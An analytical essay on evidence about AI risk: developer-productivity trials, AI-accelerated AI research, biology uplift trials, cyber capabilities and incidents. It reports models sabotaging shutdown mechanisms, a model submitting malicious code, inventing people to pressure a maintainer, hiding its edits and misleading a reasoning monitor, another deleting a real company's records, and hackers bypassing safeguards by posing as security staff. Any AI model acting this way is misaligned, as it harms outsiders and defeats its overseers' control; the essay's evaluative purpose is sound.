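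The best-known field evidence against AI's usefulness is METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

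This is consistent with the time horizons from the same period. METR bases those on how long tasks take people who are new to a project, whereas these developers knew their projects very well. An assistant without that knowledge can easily take up more of an expert's time than it saves.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools from August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considered these figures unreliable because 30% to 50% of the developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the true gain was probably larger.

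A skeptic who still cites the 19% slowdown is relying on a result from tools that are nearly two years old. The gap between how fast the developers thought they worked and their measured speed is still relevant. METR (May 2026) treated a survey of Anthropic's staff as little evidence about risk, partly because of this gap and partly because of the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

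### AI systems that do AI research

Long autonomous work would matter most in AI research, because Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong in the case of recursive self-improvement.

Many researchers expected choosing which experiment to run to remain a human skill for longer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill by having Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended research problems, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that they matched the best experts less than four months earlier. This result is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that the same model could not design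 a usable test. One likely reason for the difference is that *TasteVal* measures progress per unit of computing power, which can be counted, while METR's staff had to judge whether an idea was worth having.

The most thorough study of a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and read internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) shows how uncertain that estimate is. An index of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible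 for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If the estimate is right, each researcher must be working much faster, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of it and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Improving algorithms in turn takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these count equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, a gain of about ten times, close to the twelvefold gain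 that Anthropic's staff report informally. But the result depends heavily on that equal weighting. If labour counted twice as much as computing power, five times the labour would be enough. METR also has good reason to distrust what staff say about their own speed.

Google DeepMind reported the opposite in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and an internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind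 chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements could both be true if AI's help grew after October, or if progress would have slowed without it. The October report deserves more weight until Google publishes newer figures, because it rests on measurements rather than a manager's impression.

A skeptic can treat both findings as evidence about whether progress is about to become rapid. As a rough guess, METR's finding is three times as likely if it is as if it isn't, and Google's steady index is half as likely. Together they give a ratio of 1.5, which would raise a 20% estimate of the chance of rapid progress to 27%. Using the expert panel's figures, the estimated risk of a catastrophe by 2100 would then rise from 3.6% to about 4.2%. METR's finding alone would have raised it to 5.4%, so someone who has read only about Anthropic has probably raised their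 estimate too much.

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 and found a substantial improvement on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Could a model survive on its own?

The shared crux in the 2023 forecasting study was whether evaluators would find that a model could plan to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, which is a different kind of autonomy from working alone for long periods.

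Copying themselves is the ability that models have come closest to having. In 2025 the AI Security Institute tested five models for its *RepliBench* suite and found that they could rent servers, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy a model's parameters out of weakly protected systems. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now many generations old, passed more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The obstacle for a frontier model is the security of the data centre where its developer keeps the parameters. Open-weight models don't face this obstacle because their parameters are public.

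The evidence that AI systems can acquire resources is mixed. The 2025 models often failed the identity checks that banks and cloud companies use. Today's models hack much better, which could let them steal computing power. They can also act under false identities in the real world, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it made fake accounts during a test by the institute in July 2026. None of this amounts to a steady income that pays for servers.

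Evidence on avoiding shutdown is the thinnest. Palisade Research found in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to interfere. This is evidence that some models will resist shutdown in an artificial setting, but it doesn't test whether they could stay online for weeks while competent people try to find every copy. That would take long, messy work against an opponent, which is where agents look weakest.

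Read literally, the question asks only whether a model could plan these things, and the answer by December 2026 is probably yes. Published tests do not establish that any model could carry out the whole plan against people trying to stop it, and METR's major assessments this autumn were about research speed. Still, skeptics should not wait for a formal announcement before revising their views. The median doubter in 2023 would have put the risk of catastrophe at 1% with the finding and about 0.09% without it. Someone who keeps those two numbers but now sees a 30% chance of the finding must already put the risk at about 0.36%. At a 45% chance, they would reach 0.5%, the threshold for supporting the $50 billion licensing law.

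### What would settle it

To measure economic effects, companies could choose a fixed sample of real delegated tasks, remove those that no employee can do, and rerun the rest with each new model. That would remove the two main objections to the present figures, which are that the mix of tasks changes and that some tasks are impossible. If the 80% horizon on such a sample reached a full working week, much of the case for expecting slow adoption in office work would be gone. If it stayed under an hour through 2027 while the horizon on METR's chart kept doubling, people who extrapolate from the chart should stop using it to predict effects on jobs.

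Resolving this disagreement requires a test in which someone tries to stop the agent. An evaluator could build a sealed imitation of the internet, with cloud companies, payment systems and identity checks, and give an agent one rented server, a few hundred dollars and a copy of its own parameters. A professional security team would then try to shut it down. If copies were still running and paying their own bills after 30 days in at least half of 20 trials, skeptics could no longer object that the model barely had the three abilities. If the team removed every copy within a few days, people worried about this risk should lower their estimates of it more than they would after another year without an incident, because evaluators would have looked hard for the danger and not found it.

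Evaluators should run the test on both the best open-weight model and the best restricted one. If only the restricted model survived, that would strengthen the case for controlling its release. If the open-weight model survived too, controlling releases would come too late, and requiring cloud companies to check who rents their servers would make more sense.

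## Does AI help people make biological weapons?

A skeptic who judges AI by its marginal risk wants to know what a model adds to what people can already learn from textbooks and search engines. An uplift study measures that added ability directly, while benchmarks and time horizons measure the model on its own. An uplift study can therefore persuade people who aren't persuaded by high scores. It also comes close to testing the trigger in Karnofsky's main example, AI help for a novice weapon-builder.

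### How researchers measure uplift

1. They recruit people like those they are worried about, usually novices.

2. They split these people at random into two groups. The control group can use the internet, and the treatment group can use the internet and AI. Because chance decides who gets AI, a large gap between the groups is unlikely to come from differences in talent.

3. Both groups attempt the same task, a safer stand-in for a dangerous one. Ideally, the people who mark the results don't know who had AI.

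4. The researchers divide the success rate with AI by the rate without it, which gives the risk ratio. If 20% succeed with AI and 10% without it, the ratio is 2. They report it with a 95% interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

Most studies of this kind share weaknesses that can make AI's help look smaller or larger than it is. Samples are small because laboratory time is expensive, so a real effect can go unnoticed. Participants are often novices, who are easy to recruit, but a trained biologist may be a likelier attacker and may get more out of a model. The models are often out of date by the time the results appear, which makes the results too reassuring. The stand-in task covers only part of what an attacker would have to do, so if AI helps with that part but not the others, the study overstates how much it helps overall.

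### From written plans to a virology exam

The first studies tested planning. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked teams at the research organisation RAND to plan an attack on paper, with or without a chatbot, and concluded that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk. The same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a test with 50 biology experts and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive.

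Skeptics could cite both results, but neither is strong evidence. RAND's study had only 15 groups of three people, and Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the limits of both studies made them more useful for guiding future research than policy. The studies are also nearly three years old, and they tested even older models.

In 2025 attention moved to the Virology Capabilities Test, 279 questions about solving practical lab problems. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) it measures knowledge relevant to the risk rather than the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. A high score therefore shows that a model could give good advice, but not whether a novice could follow it.

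Anthropic ran its own uplift trial that year. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and those written with Claude's help were notably better. The institute listed no comparable trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The trial tested only written plans, though, and the most valuable evidence would come from a laboratory.

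### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported such a trial in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in biology.

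The study randomly assigned 77 of its 153 participants to use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attempt five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic code. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the AI companies founded, helped fund the study but had no authority over its design.

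Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The risk ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters, more than doubling it, or anything in between.

The other outcomes suggest that AI gave some help. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to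 2.62. They put the chance that AI helped at about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The participants' records help explain the small effect. In the DNA assembly task, people with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Four in ten people with AI never showed it a picture, and the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than the rest.

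This may be because laboratory skill comes from watching and practising, which a chatbot can't replace, or because the participants were poor at using their tools. The first explanation better supports a skeptic's position, because the second is reassuring only until people get better at using AI or the models stop making such mistakes.

### Much larger gains on a screen

The same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect on computer-based work. Novices spent up to 13 hours on a problem, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat the experts, who had no AI and 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all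 the help the models could give. About 90% of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

The study was small. Ten people answered the written questions, taking turns with and without AI, and 47 other people who could program did the coding tasks. Everyone knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the questions online. Still, these flaws seem too small to explain a fourfold difference.

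Together, the two studies suggest that AI in mid-2025 gave novices a lot of knowledge but little extra laboratory skill. This supports a skeptic's view of untrained attackers, but it is much weaker evidence about people who already have the skill and lack the knowledge. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run, and that researchers should start piloting them now.

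### What the experts expected

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of experts and generalist forecasters on biological risk. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. If AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, that estimate would rise to 1.5%. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that o3 had matched the best team by April 2025.

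An expert who meant that forecast should therefore have moved to about 1.5%, unless something else had reassured them. Few seem to have done so. Later in 2025, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists who had not yet seen the results of the laboratory trial (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. Not all of the respondents had made the earlier forecast, and the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should if anything have raised the estimate.

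Some of them may not have heard about o3's score. Others may have decided, after AI passed the test, that it meant less than they had thought. That is legitimate if they learned something new about the test, but otherwise it is the excuse that if-then commitments are supposed to prevent.

The trial gave them a better reason for doubting the test. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%. Specialists had expected AI to take longer to pass the exam, and they assumed too readily that an AI that could pass it would help a novice in the laboratory.

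After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### How much the null result should reassure

A trial that finds no significant difference is reassuring only if it was likely to detect a real one. Hong and colleagues designed their trial assuming that about 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer succeeded, so the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

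The trial would therefore have missed a doubling 64% of the time. If AI made no difference, it would have found no significant benefit at least 95% of the time. That result is only about 1.5 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it causes a doubling, so a supporter of rules who thought the two equally likely should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%.

The counts give a little more information. Nine people completed the core tasks, and four of them had AI. The groups were almost the same size, so if AI made no difference, each success was about equally likely to come from either group. If AI doubled the odds of success, each was about twice as likely to come from the AI group. You can use this to calculate how probable a split of four and five was in each case.

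| If AI really… | Chance that the trial would miss it | Chance of a four–five split | Confidence afterwards, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| made no difference | – | 25% | – |
| doubled the odds | 64% | 10% | 29% |
| tripled the odds | 27% | 4% | 14% |

The last column compares each effect with no effect. A supporter who believed that chatbots in 2025 tripled a novice's chances should have mostly given up that belief, and one who believed they doubled those chances should have become doubtful. The evidence on the intermediate steps makes a smaller benefit more likely than none.

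This evidence covers only the models of summer 2025. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and many more have followed. If there is a 50% chance that today's models are so much better that the trial no longer applies to them, the supporter's confidence in a doubling should fall only to about 40%. Someone who worries mainly about trained biologists should hardly change their view, because the trial included none.

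### How large an effect should move a skeptic

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how their estimates would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models gave a different result. The median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and to 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded. The first increase implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which is modest given how much AI would have helped the novices. The forecasters presumably saw laboratory skill as one of several obstacles, since an attacker must also obtain materials, avoid detection and spread the disease.

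Suppose an outbreak would cost $1 trillion and a regulation would remove half of the risk that AI adds. The result with 25% success implies that AI adds 0.4 percentage points of risk a year. By the decision rule from earlier, the regulation would then be worth adopting if it cost less than $2 billion a year.

A duty to test models and block dangerous biology requests might cost $500 million a year, mostly in delayed research. It would be worth having if AI added 0.1 percentage points of risk. On the forecasters' scale, that corresponds very roughly to the share of novices who succeed rising from 5% to 10%. A licensing law costing $5 billion a year would be worth having only if AI added a full percentage point of risk, which corresponds to about half of novices succeeding. If an outbreak would cost $10 trillion, a tenth as much added risk would justify either measure.

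The trial by Hong and colleagues can't rule out the smaller of these effects. The top of its interval is 2.62 times the control group's 6.6% success rate, or about 17%. So a skeptic can use the trial to argue against licensing, but not to show that a testing duty would be wasted.

A bigger trial could settle the matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 340 people in each group, more than four times as many as in the first trial. That trial cost $1.9 million, and Righetti says that most of the costs are fixed, so the larger one should cost less than $8.5 million, a small fraction of what either rule costs in a year. Forecasters do not expect it to find much. Their median guess was that if the original trial were repeated, 7% of people with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A skeptic who shares that expectation should be willing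 to say that a 10% success rate with AI would change their mind.

The case for a rule also depends on how much risk it would remove. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus. It fell to 0.4% with two sets of safeguards, which would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. Under the first set, developers would keep the parameters of frontier models private and stop users from talking a model out of its restrictions. Under the second, companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen their customers and orders.

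Narayanan and Kapoor would doubt the first set, but they already favour screening DNA orders, which works the same way whichever AI model a customer has used. A skeptic who thinks AI companies can't contain the knowledge has more reason than most to support this screening.

### Where companies have drawn their lines

Companies have not waited for a conclusive trial to act. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025), it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help. Because the company was acting on uncertainty, its decision adds little evidence of danger beyond the tests that prompted it. Fortune (2025) reported that in June of that year OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of o3 to reach the high-risk level in the company's own framework.

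Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. As *CB Threat Models* summarises it, a model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A model crosses CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

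The November judgement rested partly on an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on stand-in research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. In the two scenarios, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. The participants may also have misjudged how much the model helped. METR's software developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, so a control group would have been more informative than the participants' own guesses.

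Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed the line, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have counted as crossing it. Each model does a little better than the last, and at some point one will be able to do something quite different. Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic's method would catch that change in advance. This is a serious complaint for anyone who wants to write capability triggers into law.

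The wording of the CB-2 threshold has changed too. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it originally described a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. The newer version requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on a plain reading, a model that greatly helped a competent team could meet the old threshold and not the new one. A company may have good reasons to improve a vague definition, but if it does so while its models are approaching the threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change was meant to avoid it.

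Safeguards can also block harmless work, which supports part of the skeptics' case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards for general release, while biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos. The filters on an earlier version, Fable 5, stopped so much harmless work that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If a regulator had written the original filters into a rule, loosening them might have taken much longer. But Anthropic could make this correction because it had already built the filters and seen how people used them.

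Righetti draws a similar lesson from the laboratory trial. Good filters take months to develop, so a company that starts only when a trial finds danger will be late. Righetti recommends building them early and running large trials about twice a year to check what the quicker tests suggest. Between trials, a company might have to tolerate somewhat more risk for a few months, which is acceptable if it can tighten a model's safeguards after release. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because people will already have downloaded it, so the trial would have to come before release.

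## Cyberattacks and other incidents

The evidence on AI and biological weapons comes almost entirely from trials and forecasts, but the evidence on cyberattacks includes real events because hackers already use AI. Test results, near misses and cases of harm deserve different weights. In a test, a model shows a capability in an exercise, such as taking over a simulated company network. In a near miss, a model or its user took real steps toward harm, but something stopped them. In a case of harm, someone outside a test lost data, money or their life.

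Superforecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that actual harm would shift their views most. This makes sense because a test doesn't show whether criminals would use the method or whether their targets would stop them. Actual harm shows that criminals used it and the defenses failed, though how much the AI contributed often remains unclear.

### How big a jump was Mythos Preview?

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave selected companies access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noted that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. But the AI critic Gary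 Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted an observer who thought the model "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate it. Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, replied to critics of his own alarmed video and put the chance of exaggeration at 50/50. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls for urgent government action based on much the same evidence.

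By June more evidence was available, and Epoch AI distinguished two skills that had been blurred together in the argument. An attacker needs both vulnerability discovery, which means finding a weakness in software, and exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working break-in.

For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people saw no difference between the two models because they looked at results for an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks where both models already scored close to the maximum.

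The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the length of hacking tasks that models can finish has been doubling every few months, and that recent models have exceeded its earlier trends. Epoch's index includes AISI's tests, so the two are not independent evidence.

The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But companies were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic. One start-up reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, one of the world's most heavily audited code libraries, which its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI scanners.

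Skeptics who thought this kind of hacking skill was years away were wrong. Those who expected it but trust defenders to cope have lost about seven months of preparation. That loss affects the people who patch hospital servers more than it affects the case for or against any particular law.

### Defenders gain too

Skeptics reply that the same skills protect software, and Epoch's review has a good deal of support for this. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models did a year's worth of its usual testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. The model's skill at exploits also helps defenders waste less time on false alarms, because building a working attack is a good way to check that a suspected flaw is real.

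Whether AI helps defenders depends on how fast they act. Suppose criminals used to need 30 days to turn a published flaw into a working attack, and a hospital takes 20 days to install a fix, so it is protected in time. If AI cuts the 30 days to one, the hospital is exposed for 19 days each time a flaw is published. Using AI to find more flaws can make this worse for a while, because each published fix shows attackers where the weakness was. The same technology may therefore help a software company with its own AI scanners while leaving the hospital worse off.

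Epoch expects that if abilities like these became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. Its index is not enough to determine the balance between attack and defence, because only one of its benchmarks is explicitly about defence.

Open-weight models will soon provide a test. AISI found this summer that the best of them matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure in October. Open-weight models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview are therefore likely to be available soon, if they aren't already. If break-ins at a fixed sample of hospitals and schools stayed flat through 2027, people who fear such models should become much less worried. A sharp rise would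 be equally strong evidence against the skeptic's view.

### Four questions to ask about an incident

1. Would it have happened without AI? If so, the event shows that people use AI and has little to do with marginal risk. Often the answer is that something similar would have happened on a smaller scale, and then only the difference counts.

2. Who reported it, and what did they stand to gain? An AI company that catches criminals using its model advertises both the model's power and its own vigilance. Victims often prefer to keep quiet.

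3. Was the failure in the model or in how people used it? A model that obeys a criminal calls for better screening of users. A model that breaks into a stranger's system to finish its homework has to be trained differently, or kept away from the internet.

4. Would a proposed rule have stopped it? To answer this, a person has to name the rule and the step at which it would have made a difference. An incident that no proposed rule would have touched can raise *p*, the probability of a catastrophe, without raising *r*, the share of the risk that the rule removes.

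### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude to break into other organisations' systems. Two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributed the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

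Its most striking claim was that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the major steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

A state-backed group with plenty of resources would almost certainly have attacked some of these targets anyway, so AI added scale. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, each of them could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller. Anthropic could see only what the hackers did with Claude, so its estimate leaves out any work they did elsewhere. If people did 40% of the work, the multiplier falls to 2.5. Claude's output also included supposedly stolen passwords that didn't work and public information presented as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results.

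Outside experts disagreed about how autonomous the operation had been, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that some researchers suspected a marketing tactic. Anthropic did have something to gain, but a pure advertisement would have left out the passwords Claude invented and the fact that the hackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as employees of legitimate security firms.

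The campaign is good evidence that AI multiplies the output of skilled hackers. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially mount similar attacks, but the campaign is weak evidence for that because professionals ran it.

A test before release would probably not have stopped the hackers, because they had split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic stopped them through monitoring, banned their accounts over about ten days, and warned the organisations affected. A legal duty to watch for misuse and notify victims would make this standard practice at every company that runs a model for its customers. It would do nothing about hackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company can monitor them.

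### Tests that reached real people

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving one of their test systems. The institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model went beyond the exercise and took action against real people and organisations on the internet. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

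In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm, so this was a near miss.

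The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. A skeptic can fairly object that the public never uses a model in this state. But the models deceived people without being instructed to, and in some runs a model overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly.

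AISI and Anthropic then investigated the causes separately, and Anthropic published its findings in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often used invalid reasoning to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. These results weaken the most reassuring explanation, that the model honestly mistook real people for part of the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) lists alignment failures among the causes.

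Anthropic had already found similar cases in its own testing, and some did real damage. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a credential from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted records. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

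Anthropic at first called these cases closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and behaved recklessly. In reruns, hints that the setting was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect ordinary tools such as monitoring and access limits to keep capable systems under control, and these incidents provide evidence for and against that view. A human reviewer stopped the UK attack, and Anthropic found that the filters on its general-release model, Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at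 stake. AISI also judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. As a rough guess, the whole episode was twice as likely if ordinary controls will eventually fail as if they will hold. That would lower someone's confidence in those controls from 60% to about 43%.

The evidence on newer models is mixed. When Anthropic recreated its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. AISI also found that newer Claude models behaved better, but that they mentioned being tested more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change. If awareness explains it, the lower rate is hardly reassuring. By contrast, AISI found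 in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

Compulsory testing before release would probably not have prevented any of these incidents. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning, and the UK incident happened during a government test. The Record reported that the incidents raised questions about liability, disclosure and containment. A containment rule would have helped most, because Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. Such a rule would cost little, and a skeptic who opposes licensing has no obvious reason to oppose it.

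### The school in Minab

AI's part in a far deadlier event is still in dispute. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

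Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision.

Everyone who has spoken has an interest in what gets blamed. An official who blames the software draws attention away from the people who ignored the warnings, and the two companies would lose customers if their products were at fault.

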